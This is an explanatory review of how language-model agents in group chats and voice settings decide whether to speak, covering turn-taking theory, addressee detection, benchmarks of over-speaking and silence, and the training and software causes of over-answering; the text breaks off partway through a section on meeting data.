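# Deciding when to speak: language model agents in multi-party conversations and group chats

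## How people take turns in a group, and what an AI participant must decide

A multi-party conversation has three or more participants, as in a family group chat, a project channel at work, a meeting, or a conversation among friends at a table. One participant may be an agent built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue any text it receives. The agent can look things up, keep a list, or correct a date. Much of what people write in the group has nothing to do with the agent, but it receives every message, and after each one it must make the speak-or-silent decision, which is whether to contribute or say nothing.

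Designers have had little practice building agents for group conversation. In *Multi-Party Conversational Agents*, Sapkota, Shah and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 70 research articles and noted that most conversational agents were built for two-party conversation. In a group, an agent must decide when to speak and whom to address as well as what to say. People routinely make the same decisions, mostly without noticing, and the standard account of how they do it is half a century old.

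### Sharing the floor

In *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson used tape recordings of ordinary talk to explain several facts about how people take turns. Overwhelmingly, one person talks at a time. Overlaps are common but brief, and most changes of speaker happen with little or no gap, even though nobody has fixed the order or length of turns beforehand.

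Their explanation starts from the units out of which people build a turn: a sentence, a clause, a phrase, sometimes a single word. A listener can usually tell where the unit under way is going to end, which is how the next speaker manages to come in on time. Sacks and colleagues called the end of such a unit a transition-relevance place, a point at which the speaker may change. Whether it does change depends on a short set of rules, which apply in this order:

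1. If the current speaker has selected someone to go next, that person has the right and the obligation to speak, and nobody else has either.
2. If the current speaker has selected no one, anyone else may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the current speaker may carry on, but need not.

If the current speaker does carry on, the same options come round again at the next transition-relevance place.

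Only the rule about selection obliges someone to speak, while the others just permit it, so silence can mean two different things. After a question to Ben, everyone hears silence as his pause before answering. After a remark that selected no one, silence can grow into a lapse. In one of the transcripts, two people chatting about shoes and a sweater fall quiet for ninety seconds, and nothing has gone wrong. An agent that treats every silence as an opening to speak will therefore misread some of them.

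The central technique for selecting the next speaker, according to Sacks and colleagues, is to attach a name (or a look) to an utterance that calls for a particular kind of reply, such as a question, an invitation or a complaint. Addressing someone is not enough by itself. When Mark answers a question from Sharon, he is addressing her, but she need not speak next, and in the recording she doesn't. Ruthie laughs, and then Karen, whom Mark had been talking about, speaks up. A speaker can also select someone without using a name. Asking "Where?" selects whoever spoke last. When two couples are talking and one person proposes going to the movies, the proposal selects somebody from the other couple, which a listener can recognize only by knowing who is with whom.

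### What a third person changes

The rules refer only to a current speaker and a next one, which covers everyone in a two-person conversation. A listener who passes up a chance to speak there is sure to get a turn eventually. With three or more people, no particular listener is guaranteed the next turn or required to take it. A listener who wants to speak has to start at the first opportunity, because another listener may take it and then select someone else. Sacks and colleagues also found that the person who spoke just before the current speaker tends to speak next. This tendency has no visible effect between two people, but it can leave out one person in a group of three, and in a group of four it can leave out two, who may then start a conversation of their own.

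In a one-to-one chat with an AI assistant, every message the user sends is addressed to the assistant and selects it as the next speaker, so silence is almost never the right choice. A system built for that setting doesn't need to distinguish "a turn has ended" from "it is my turn", because the two always coincide. An assistant in a group has to make that distinction, because when one person finishes, the next turn may belong to someone else.

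An agent's speed makes this problem worse. The rule that the first starter gets the turn works among people because they all need about the same time to start. Software that can compose a reply in a second could win nearly every open turn. So the 1974 rules specify when an agent may speak and when it must, but not whether it should take an open turn.

### Addressed, mentioned, or neither

The sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) thought the word "hearer" was far too crude. In *Forms of Talk*, he distinguished between the addressed recipient of a remark, unaddressed recipients, who are also official participants, and bystanders, who are within earshot but have no official part in the talk. He added that two-person talk tells us little about how such roles work in general.

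Suppose Dana, Owen and Ruth are planning a weekend on an island in a group chat that includes an assistant called Pip. Dana writes, "Pip, when is the last ferry on Sunday?" Pip replies that it leaves at half past seven. Dana addressed Pip, so silence would have been a failure. Owen then asks Ruth whether she has booked the cottage. Pip can read the question, but it is for Ruth to answer. Ruth says she has, and that Pip's packing list saved her an hour. She mentions Pip but is talking to Owen, so a reply from Pip such as "Glad it helped!" would add nothing useful. A little later, Owen suggests staying for dinner on Sunday and catching the nine o'clock boat. Nobody has addressed or mentioned Pip, but it has the timetable, which shows no nine o'clock boat, so it has a reason to speak.

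Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Speak or Stay Silent*, used these same four situations to sort some 120,000 decision points, which they drew from workplace meetings, the television series *Friends* and companies' earnings calls. Two call for speech: direct address, and a contribution that the context calls for although no one has named the speaker. The other two call for silence, one where the person is a bystander to other people's exchange and one where somebody mentions the person without addressing them. (Their "bystander" is looser than Goffman's. Pip is a member of the chat, so Goffman would have called it an unaddressed recipient.)

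People also find it hard to tell when someone is being talked about rather than talked to. Three annotators read 360 moments from *Friends* and judged whether a given character should speak next. They were right about 83% of the time when the character was addressed directly and 78% when the character was a bystander, but only 28% when someone had merely mentioned the character. In most of the cases with a mention, they expected the character to speak, but somebody else did in the script. Some of these errors reflect real difficulty, and some come from the scoring. Bhagtani and colleagues took the correct answer from whoever spoke next, but on an open turn a person who stayed quiet might just as well have spoken. Karen, for example, did speak when Mark talked about her. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect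 agreement), which fits the idea that many such moments have more than one acceptable outcome.

### Typed chat and speech

While one person in a spoken conversation talks, the others mostly cannot. A listening agent has to work out whether the speaker has finished or is only pausing for breath. Bhagtani and colleagues observe that existing voice assistants treat every pause they detect as an invitation to speak.

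Typed chat removes that problem. Markman, in *To Send or Not to Send*, recorded the screens of six students holding a project meeting by chat and found the usual order reversed, with writers composing a turn before claiming the floor by pressing "send". The message arrives whole, so nobody can anticipate it, join in with it or talk over it. Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond What to Say* that an agent therefore has no end of turn to detect and must decide at every moment whether to contribute at all.

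What chat takes away is a reliable order. One of Markman's students had asked the group which of two formats they preferred. About forty seconds later, with no answer on the screen, she began to type that both needed more information. In the very second she finished, a teammate posted a question about the advantages of each format. Anyone reading the log sees a question followed by its answer, but she had written the "answer" before the question appeared. Markman calls this a false adjacency pair. The students took it in their stride, since the two messages happened to make sense together. An agent that sees only the log has no way to know, so it should treat the order of messages as weak evidence of who is replying to whom. (The same accident can befall the agent's own reply, if a person posts the answer while the agent is still composing.)

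Speech and chat also differ in how a needless message affects the group. In speech it keeps someone else from talking, while in chat the others can go on typing, but the message stays on the screen and they all have to read past it.

### The decision and its errors

Bhagtani and colleagues give the decision a simple form. Let $C_t = (u_1, u_2, \ldots, u_t)$ be the conversation so far, where each $u_i$ is one utterance and each utterance has a speaker. For a participant $k$ who did not produce the latest utterance, the task is to output

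$$d_k \in \{\text{SPEAK}, \text{SILENT}\}$$

given $C_t$. They ask about one participant, and make no attempt to predict which of several people will talk next, because an assistant in a group controls only its own participation.

*When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) measures two kinds of error separately. The false interruption rate is how often the agent speaks on turns where it should stay silent. The missed intervention rate is how often it stays silent on turns where it should speak. Balanced accuracy, which Bhagtani and colleagues report, is the average of the agent's accuracy on these two kinds of turn, so it equals 1 minus the average of the two error rates.

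Accuracy is misleading when most messages call for silence. If 10 of 100 messages call for the agent to speak, an agent that always answers makes the right decision on 10 messages, and one that never answers does so on 90. A more selective agent that speaks on 8 of the 10 messages that call for it and on 9 of the other 90 makes the right decision on 89.

| Agent | Accuracy | False interruption rate | Missed intervention rate | Balanced accuracy |
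|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 10% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always silent | 90% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Selective | 89% | 10% | 20% | 85% |

The agent that never speaks has the highest plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy gives both mindless policies 50%, the same as chance, and the selective agent a far higher score. The group may still be unhappy with the selective agent, because 9 of its 17 messages were unwanted. Its false interruption rate was only 10%, but that produced 9 unwanted messages because turns calling for silence outnumbered the rest nine to one.

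The proportion of "speak" turns matters a great deal, and it differs between published datasets. In When2Speak, about 14% of roughly 217,000 examples call for speech, compared with about 49% in the collection of Bhagtani and colleagues. An agent that never spoke would score 86% plain accuracy on the full When2Speak dataset and 51% on the full Bhagtani collection. Neither proportion is a measurement of ordinary group chats. Nama and colleagues had a language model write the When2Speak conversations and told it to bring the agent in one to three times in each. They also report that 86% of the "speak" turns come without anyone explicitly addressing the agent, and regard this as realistic. But they told the model to avoid explicit address except in follow-ups, so the figure mostly reflects those instructions.

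### When speaking is worth it

The error rates measure how often an agent goes wrong, but not how much each mistake matters. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) offers a way to account for this. It describes LookOut, an assistant from Microsoft Research that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. The user either wants help or does not, and the assistant either acts or does not, so there are four possible outcomes, each with its own value. The assistant should act when the expected value of acting is higher than that of doing nothing.

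The same reasoning carries over to the group. Let $p$ be the probability that a contribution is wanted, $b$ the benefit of a wanted contribution compared with silence, and $c$ the cost of a needless interruption compared with silence. Speaking gains $b$ with probability $p$ and loses $c$ with probability $1-p$. It is worthwhile when $pb > (1-p)c$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

Suppose a needless interruption does three times as much harm as a wanted contribution does good, so that $c = 3$ and $b = 1$. The threshold is then 3/4. An agent that puts $p$ at 0.6 should keep quiet, although its contribution is more likely wanted than not, because speaking has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. With the same values, the selective agent in the table does worse than the silent one, despite its balanced accuracy of 85%. Its 8 wanted messages add 8 points and its 9 needless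 ones subtract 27, for a total of −19, while the silent agent scores 0.

Everything then hangs on $b$ and $c$, and these move with the situation. Horvitz noted that unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold, and that failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. LookOut let users set the values, or the thresholds, themselves. That is harder in a group, where the members may disagree and where one person may get the benefit while everybody bears the interruption. Horvitz also gave the assistant a middle option, to ask whether the user wanted help, for probabilities too high to ignore and too low to act on. This too is worth less in a group chat, since the question is itself one more message for everyone to read. (LookOut could also defer its offer to a better moment, which adds waiting to the options.)

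An agent that Tanaka and colleagues built for Werewolf combines the 1974 turn-taking rules with a threshold for speaking. Werewolf is a party game of hidden roles in which talking too much or too little can look suspicious. At each new message, and after ten seconds of silence, a language model classifies the moment as the agent's own turn, an open turn, or someone else's turn. The agent also scores its best candidate thought from 1 to 5 on how much it is worth saying. On its own turn the agent always speaks. The score must normally reach 4.0 on an open turn and 4.3 on someone else's turn, because speaking ahead of a player who is expected to reply requires a better reason. The scores are not probabilities, and Tanaka and colleagues chose the two thresholds by trial and error, not from an estimate of how much an interruption harms the other players.

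## Why chat-tuned models answer messages meant for others

Suppose Owen asks Ruth whether she has booked the cottage, and the assistant Pip answers. The language model behind Pip may have learned in training to reply to every message. Or the software around the model may have requested a reply and posted whatever came back, in which case good judgement in the model would not have helped. Whoever has to fix Pip needs to know the cause, because changing a few lines of software takes much less work than retraining the model. Researchers have tested some of these explanations but only inferred others from the way developers build assistants.

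### Training data in which every message gets a reply

Developers build chat-tuned models from a base model, which has learned only to continue text, not to answer anyone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on how developers train assistants, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and what looks like leftover text from a web page about that year.

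To make an assistant, developers train the base model further on example conversations in which a reply always follows the user's message, so the examples never show the assistant staying silent. A base model continuing the log of the island chat can in effect keep Pip quiet by starting the next line with Ruth's name, but in a one-to-one chat format the next line always belongs to the assistant. Nama and colleagues argue in general terms that training optimizes for the best possible response to a prompt, on the assumption that there should be one. They offer this as background and do not test it.

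Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would give a base model and its chat-tuned version the same group conversations and compare how often each one speaks. The closest comparison comes from two-party chat. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models to write the human side of real conversations with ChatGPT, so that the models could act as users when testing assistants. The training also taught the models to end a conversation by producing a special marker. For each model size, the researchers trained one model from the base version and another from the chat-tuned version, then compared when each left with when real users left in another set of conversations. They scored the match with F1, which is high only if a model leaves at most of the right moments and at few of the wrong ones.

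The 8-billion-parameter model scored 63.5 out of 100 when training started from the base version and 57.0 when it started from the chat-tuned one. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 56.8 and 45.2. So some assistant behavior remained even after training on about a million examples of how users behave. Assistants that were only prompted to play a user did much worse, scoring from 1.4 (GPT-4o) to 15.3 (GPT-4o mini). GPT-4o mini seldom left the conversation, but when it did, a real user had usually left at the same point.

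Another of their tests is closer to Pip's mistake. A model playing the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A model that stays in character should not give one, since the user it is playing wanted to know. Assistant models prompted to play the user answered their own question in roughly 20% to 60% of conversations.

These results make the training explanation more plausible but don't settle it. Leaving a conversation with one partner is a different decision from staying silent while three friends talk. The chat-tuned Llama models had also been through several kinds of training, so the comparison cannot show which kind caused the effect.

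There is better evidence that the proportion of silence in the training data affects how readily a model speaks. In *Multi-Party Chat* (2023), Wei, Shuster and colleagues trained models to play one character in a three-way role-play and to output a silence token whenever it was another character's turn. Silence was the right output in two thirds of the examples, and models trained on the full data tended to output only silence. The researchers then discarded some of the silent examples, but even their best model, trained with 90% of them removed, picked the next speaker correctly only 36.5% of the time, hardly better than the baseline.

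Something similar happened in speech. *CounselPlex* (2026) describes a counselling model that never produced a backchannel, the "mhm" with which a listener shows attention without taking the turn. Its developers put this down to training data that contained no overlapping backchannels. When they trained a variant on data with backchannels, it went too far the other way and took over the turn in 98% of the test cases that called for a backchannel at most. (They trained the main model only once, so some of the difference could be chance.)

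In both studies, changing the data changed the model's habit. It is still an inference that ordinary assistants acquired their habit from ordinary chat data, and another explanation is possible. In *Large Language Models Know What To Say But Not When To Speak* (2024), Umair, Sarathy and de Ruiter found that language models were far worse than people at spotting points in a speaker's turn where a listener could come in. They suspected that the cause was poor prompts or too little spoken conversation in the original training text. If the cause was the training text, part of the problem existed before chat tuning.

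### Preference training that never considers silence

After the example conversations, developers usually train an assistant on preferences. People, or another model, see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each reply a score $r$. In the standard form, the probability that reply $A$ beats reply $B$ as an answer to message $x$ is

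$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The developers then train the assistant to write replies that score highly.

If every pair in the data consists of two replies, the data contain no information about how silence would score. For example, Pip might give two answers to Owen's question to Ruth, one wrong and rambling and the other correct and friendly. The friendly one wins, and Pip becomes slightly more likely to write such answers, although both were unwelcome. This follows from how the method works, but no experiment has isolated the effect in a text assistant.

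One case from speech shows that training on rewards can make a model more talkative. *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It* (2026) compares the speech model Lychee-FD with three further-trained versions. In one test item, the model answers a question and then hears 100 seconds of silence. A version trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs, started talking again nine times. The original and the other two versions stayed quiet, so the result depends on the details of the training, and it comes from a single item. The researchers also sorted what speech models say into such a silence. Besides repetitions and offers of more help, they needed a category for replies to remarks that nobody had made, such as "That's a great question".

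### Software that calls the model on every message

A program written for one-to-one chat calls the model whenever a message arrives and posts the text that comes back. In a group chat, if the model always returns text, the program replies to every message, including those meant for others. Its false interruption rate is then 100%, however good the model's judgement is.

As Nama and colleagues note, the model must output something at every turn, even when it should say nothing. To let it stay silent, a developer has to choose an output that means silence and write software that withholds it from the group. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces the instruction file of an agent that receives every message in its group chats. The instructions are for the agent to respond when someone mentions it or asks it a question, when it can add real value,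 when a joke fits naturally, or when it has important misinformation to correct. They include the reminder that "Humans in group chats do not respond to every single message." During casual banter among the humans, the agent should return a fixed code instead of a reply.

Such a file gives a chat-tuned model a code to return when it should stay silent, but the model still has to use the code correctly. If it writes "I'll leave this one to Ruth" instead, a program that filters out only the code will post that sentence to everyone.

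### Voice assistants that treat a pause as an invitation

A voice assistant usually starts responding when it detects a pause. OpenAI's developer guide for its speech models, *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, describes a default setting that splits incoming audio into turns at stretches of silence. In the guide's example configuration, half a second of silence ends the turn and triggers a response, even if the speaker has only paused to think.

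OpenAI also offers a "semantic" setting, which estimates from the words whether the speaker has finished and waits longer after a sentence that trails off. This is a better way to find what Sacks and colleagues called a transition-relevance place, but it doesn't establish who should speak there. If Owen asks Ruth a question, the system will correctly detect that he has finished, and the assistant will reply. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* describes a similar default, with automatic replies based on detected speech. The API also has a setting that lets the model decide not to respond when what it hears is irrelevant, but the developer has to switch it on.

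*Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) examines how this affects the people in the room. The study uses video of museum visitors talking to a Pepper robot in 2022, and of people using ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode at home in 2025 while they played cards or read the newspaper. In both settings, people dealt with a constant risk that anything they said aloud, to anyone, would trigger a response from the machine. Some avoided this by consulting each other in "aside sequences", the paper's term for exchanges made of gestures or other signals that the machine could not pick up.

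The study is a close reading of a few episodes and gives no rate of unwanted replies. But it does help to separate the causes. The Pepper robot ran on hand-written rules and had no language model in it, and people still had to guard their speech around it. So pause detection is enough to produce the behaviour without any chat tuning. (OpenAI had not published how Advanced Voice Mode took turns. Rudaz and colleagues inferred that it relied on pauses from the company's developer documentation and from users' complaints.)

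In July 2026 OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's older voice mode, which, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*, often mistook a brief pause for the end of a question. The new model, GPT-Live-1, is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* reports that it decides several times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause or interrupt.

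This lets the model, rather than a timer, decide when to speak, so the decision again depends on the model's training. Tests of other full-duplex models suggest that a model can still be too eager to speak. *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (2026) reports that in moments that called for reflection, people replied within a second in 12% of cases, while Moshi, an open full-duplex model, did so in at least 95%. In *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026), experimenters left ten seconds of silence after various cues. Even after a neutral cue, Nvidia's PersonaPlex started to speak in 98% of trials, and only about half of what it said in those trials was relevant.

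### Eight models and 120,160 decisions

Bhagtani and colleagues ran the largest test that isolates the decision to speak. Their models only had to write SPEAK or SILENT, so the test had no software loop that forced a reply and no pause detector. Any over-answering in such a test comes from the model, its instructions or the answer key.

Of the 120,160 decision points, 11,900 come from the AMI corpus, about 100 hours of four-person design meetings, 8,970 from scripts of *Friends*, and the other 99,290 from earnings calls. The right answer was SPEAK if the participant in question produced the next utterance, and otherwise SILENT. The points divide among the four situations as follows:

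| Situation of the participant | Right answer | Decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly addressed | SPEAK | 24,307 |
| Expected to respond, though nobody named them | SPEAK | 35,089 |
| Not referenced | SILENT | 22,207 |
| Mentioned but not addressed | SILENT | 38,557 |

The even balance between speaking and silent points in AMI is artificial. In a four-person meeting, at most one of the three listeners speaks next, so at least two thirds of the points should be silent. Only half of the AMI points are, so filtering must have removed many silent ones.

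Bhagtani and colleagues tested eight chat-tuned models zero-shot: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-20b, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Each model read the conversation, took the part of one participant, and gave a one-sentence reason and a decision about whether to speak. The paper dates from March 2026, and Google and OpenAI have since released newer models.

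Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a balanced accuracy of 64.45% on the earnings calls and about 61% on the other two collections. GPT-5.2 scored between 55% and 59%. The six open models scored between 43% and 56%, around chance. On *Friends*, Qwen3-4B was right about every participant who had been explicitly addressed, but about only 6% of those who had merely been mentioned. In the AMI meetings, Mistral 7B hardly distinguished turns that called for speech from turns that called for silence. Its category scores imply that it spoke on about 85% of the former and about 87% of the latter.

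Bhagtani and colleagues concluded that most of the models have a strong bias towards speaking. To check whether overlooked instructions were the cause, they gave the instructions twice. Balanced accuracy changed by less than three points and sometimes fell, which they took as a sign that the models lack the ability to judge when to speak.

Repeating an instruction helps only if the instruction is right, and this one fits the answer key poorly. It lists nine conditions for speaking and four for staying silent. One of the nine is that somebody has asked a question of a whole group that includes the participant. In a four-person meeting, all three listeners meet that condition but at most one of them speaks next, so a model that follows the instruction perfectly gets at least two of the three wrong. Another condition tells the participant to speak when a backchannel would be natural, but Bhagtani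 and colleagues had removed utterances consisting only of fillers such as "uh-huh" from the transcripts. Some of the measured over-speaking therefore comes from models following the instruction.

The lowest scores are also hard to explain by a general tendency to speak. Qwen3-4B got 42.6% on the earnings calls, less than a model that always speaks would get. It spoke on about 87% of the turns where it should have stayed silent but only about 72% of the turns where it should have spoken, so whatever cues it followed on these calls were misleading.

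### Who spoke next and who should have spoken

The answer key records who spoke next, but on an open turn someone else might have spoken just as well. *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (Umair and de Ruiter, 2026) describes the same problem in conversation data generally, because most collections show where people responded but not where they could have.

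An example from Bhagtani and colleagues shows how this affects the score. Chandler and Joey have found a videotape with Monica's name on it in her ex-boyfriend's apartment, and Joey is slow to understand what it means. Chandler says, "Get there faster Joey!" Joey gasps but says nothing. Because Chandler also speaks next, the answer key lists SILENT as correct, and the example is placed in the "mentioned but not addressed" category. But Chandler was plainly talking to Joey, as noted in the explanation printed under the example. A model that answered SPEAK would be marked wrong despite interpreting the scene correctly. Bhagtani and colleagues do not report how many such cases the category contains.

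The human annotators' scores suggest that many labels in the answer key are questionable. The three annotators who judged moments from *Friends* averaged a balanced accuracy of 63.75%, and the best reached 66.13%. On the "mentioned but not addressed" moments, they averaged 27.67%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. People score that low only when they share an expectation that the key contradicts. Qwen3-4B's 6% is still a poor result, but it should be compared with the annotators' 28% rather than with a perfect score.

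The published scores of models and judges are not directly comparable either, because the judges saw 100 moments from each category except "not referenced", which had only 60. The full test set has a much larger share of the difficult "mentioned" moments. Weighting the models' category scores to match the judges' sample gives the last column here:

| *Friends* only, % right | Explicitly addressed | Expected to respond | Not referenced | Mentioned, not addressed | Balanced accuracy, judges' mix |
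|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three human judges | 83 | 79 | 78 | 28 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83 | 81 | 87 | 34 | 68 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98 | 81 | 58 | 22 | 63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94 | 85 | 60 | 19 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 78 | 55 | 25 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 85 | 50 | 16 | 60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 87 | 43 | 6 | 57 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100 | 91 | 38 | 6 | 57 |
| Mistral 7B | 89 | 85 | 27 | 19 | 54 |

Measured this way, Gemini 3.1 Pro does slightly better than the human judges, and several other models come close to them. By the answer key, the judges had a false interruption rate of 53% on this mix, compared with 46% for Gemini, 66% for GPT-5.2 and 82% for Qwen3-4B. The excess over the human rate is a better measure of bias than the raw rate. By that measure, there is still a bias towards speaking, but it is smaller and not every model shows it.

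The "not referenced" column gives the clearest evidence, because the human judges mostly agreed with the answer key and saw all 60 test moments. The judges got 47 right on average, compared with 52 for Gemini, 36 for GPT-5.2 and 16 for Mistral 7B. Seven of the eight models spoke up more often than people did in conversations that had nothing to do with them, and the smaller models did so by a wide margin.

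As Nama and colleagues point out, none of these conversations included an AI. Even perfectly accurate labels would therefore show only when a friend or colleague spoke, and a group may want an assistant to speak less often than that. Fine-tuning on the same labels raised balanced accuracy by up to 23 percentage points, which shows that models can learn the labels but not that a group would be happy with the result.

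Labels based on many people's judgments would help. Umair and de Ruiter used recordings of 55 turns by single speakers. For each recording, about 58 of 118 listeners had said "hmm" or "yes" aloud wherever they felt they could respond. Umair and de Ruiter marked the places where relatively many did so, which captures openings that nobody in the original conversation had used. The same method could work for Pip. If fifty people read the island chat and forty say that Pip should mention the missing nine o'clock boat, that is much better evidence than whether one person happened to speak in one transcript.

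### Models that are too quiet

The models also often stayed silent when they should have spoken. In the AMI meetings, Gemini 3.1 Pro spoke on only 53% of the turns where someone had explicitly addressed its participant. Its category scores imply a missed intervention rate of about 57% and a false interruption rate of about 21%, so the best model in the study was too quiet in work meetings. On the earnings calls, it spoke on 30% of the turns where its participant was expected to respond without being named, and GPT-5.2 did so on 32%. The criticism of the answer key applies here too, since silence would have been acceptable on some of those turns, but it doesn't excuse the models' silence when someone had addressed their participant by name.

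Whether a model answers messages meant for others depends on much more than the model itself, as results for Qwen3-8B show. On *Friends*, its false interruption rate was about 89%. When Nama and colleagues tested a model of the same name zero-shot on their own synthetic conversations, it never spoke, while the smaller Qwen3-4B interrupted on 90% of the turns where it should have stayed silent. The two studies used different conversations and required different forms of answer, which for Nama and colleagues was a single symbol with no reasoning before it. Either difference could explain the change in Qwen3-8B's behavior, and there is no way to determine which from these two studies.

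Speech models can also fail to speak up, particularly when they would have to interrupt someone. *Instruct-FD* (2026) tested whether full-duplex systems follow instructions about turn-taking, and found that they complied with instructions to interrupt in only 1.7% to 11.7% of cases. Models can also fail to correct a speaker when they don't have to interrupt. In the experiment that left ten seconds of silence after each cue, some of the cues were false statements. PersonaPlex spoke after 98% of these, but both it and Moshi corrected only about one in seven.

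## Working out who is being addressed, in text and in speech

Addressee detection means inferring who a message is directed to. An agent that guesses wrong may answer a question meant for Ruth, or it may miss one meant for itself and so break the only turn-taking rule that requires anyone to speak. The addressee alone doesn't settle whether an agent should speak, since Pip had a reason to correct Owen about the nine o'clock boat even though Owen wasn't talking to Pip.

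### One person, the group, or no one

The simplest version of the task has two labels, "for the agent" and "for someone else". Research on meetings mostly uses more. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) gave each utterance in a four-person meeting one of six labels: participant A, B, C or D, "Group" for several people, or "None" for an utterance directed at nobody.

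An utterance labelled "None" calls for no reply. The "Group" label is awkward because it includes the agent without selecting it as the next speaker, so anyone may reply.

Datasets assign these labels differently, which matters when comparing scores. Fukuda and colleagues built theirs from older annotations attached to stretches of words. They labelled an utterance "None" if it had no annotation and "Group" if it had several, so a speaker who answers Ben and then turns to Carla in one utterance counts as addressing the group. *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* (Inoue, Lala and colleagues, 2025) uses four labels for three-person talk in Japanese: A, B, C, and O for a turn after which anyone could go next. O covers both "Group" and "None".

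### The cues

In a typed chat, the clearest sign of who is being addressed is a name or an @mention, which also sends the person a notification. A name can still mislead, because the writer may be talking about the person rather than to them. In tests by Bhagtani and colleagues, people and models both found this case the hardest. A reply attached to an earlier message usually addresses whoever wrote that message. In English, "you" shows that the writer is addressing someone, but not whom or how many people. Without these cues, the best guess is often the person who spoke just before.

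Speech adds cues from the speaker's gaze, gestures and tone of voice. In *On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue*, Mori, Inoue and colleagues (2026) told annotators to consider gaze and pointing, as well as subtler cues such as how politely the speaker was talking and whether the remark touched on something only one listener knew.

Three exchanges recorded by Inoue and colleagues show how the task gets harder. The participants are discussing which city could replace Tokyo as the capital. When one asks, "What do you think, Ochi-san?", GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, correctly identifies Ochi as the addressee. In another exchange, A guesses "Tennoji?" and C replies, "Not Tennoji, but Namba, I think." C is plainly answering A and looking at A, but the model labels the reply as addressed to nobody in particular. In the third, C remarks that two parts of Nagoya are a little far apart, "aren't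 they?" The remark is meant for B, who was about to recommend Nagoya, but the model was given only the five preceding turns, and B does not speak in any of them.

### From hand-made features to prompted models

In early systems, researchers decided which cues mattered. Jovanovic and op den Akker studied how people address one another in face-to-face meetings and used their findings to define features based on words, gaze and gestures (*Towards automatic addressee identification in multi-party dialogues*, 2004). Jovanovic, op den Akker and Nijholt then fed such features to two kinds of statistical classifier (*Addressee Identification in Face-to-Face Meetings*, 2006). Both classifiers did best when they combined the conversational context, the utterance and the speaker's gaze.

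According to Mori and colleagues, studies of that period reported accuracies of around 80%. Much larger models have scored about 55% on meetings in 2026, but the two figures can't be compared fairly. The early studies used different meetings and different sets of labels. They also labelled dialogue acts (stretches of speech that each do one job, such as asking or agreeing) that people had already separated in the recordings.

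Research on typed conversation took another route. Ouchi and Tsuboi (2016), in *Addressee and Response Selection for Multi-Party Conversation*, asked a system to choose whom to address and what to say together, since the two choices constrain each other. If the reply is about a printer driver, the addressee is probably whoever has the broken printer. Sato, Ouchi and Tsuboi, in *Addressee and Response Selection for Multilingual Conversation* (2018), write the task as

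$$\text{given } x = (a_{\text{res}}, C, R), \quad \text{predict } y = (a, r).$$

Here $a_{\text{res}}$ is the participant about to respond, $C$ is the conversation so far, and $R$ is a set of candidate replies. The system picks an addressee $a$ from the people who appear in $C$ and a reply $r$ from $R$. It gets one score for the addressee, one for the reply, and one for getting both right.

The responder $a_{\text{res}}$ is part of the input, so the system does not decide whether to respond. It picks the addressee of its own next message, but a chat agent first needs to identify the addressee of the message it has just read, which this system does not do.

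Tests of prompted language models use the same set-up. Penzo, Sajedinia and colleagues, in *Do LLMs suffer from Multi-Party Hangover?* (2024), told a model who would write the next message and asked who it would be addressed to. The candidates were everyone who had spoken so far plus one invented user, included to detect random guessing. The prompt could include the messages and a record of who had written to whom, such as "Benny to Alex". Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026), cite this study as evidence that the task depends on the structure of the conversation as well as its text. A chat program with a reply button already has part of that structure, and a developer can pass it to the model with little effort.

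### Six labels in a four-person meeting

Fukuda and colleagues compared the old and new methods on the same 4,051 utterances from ten recorded meetings in the AMI corpus. After each utterance, a system had to name the addressee and predict the next speaker, without access to anything later in the meeting. The next-speaker prediction also showed whether the system expected the speaker to change, so the researchers scored three tasks: addressee detection, turn-change prediction, and next-speaker prediction on the turns where the speaker did change.

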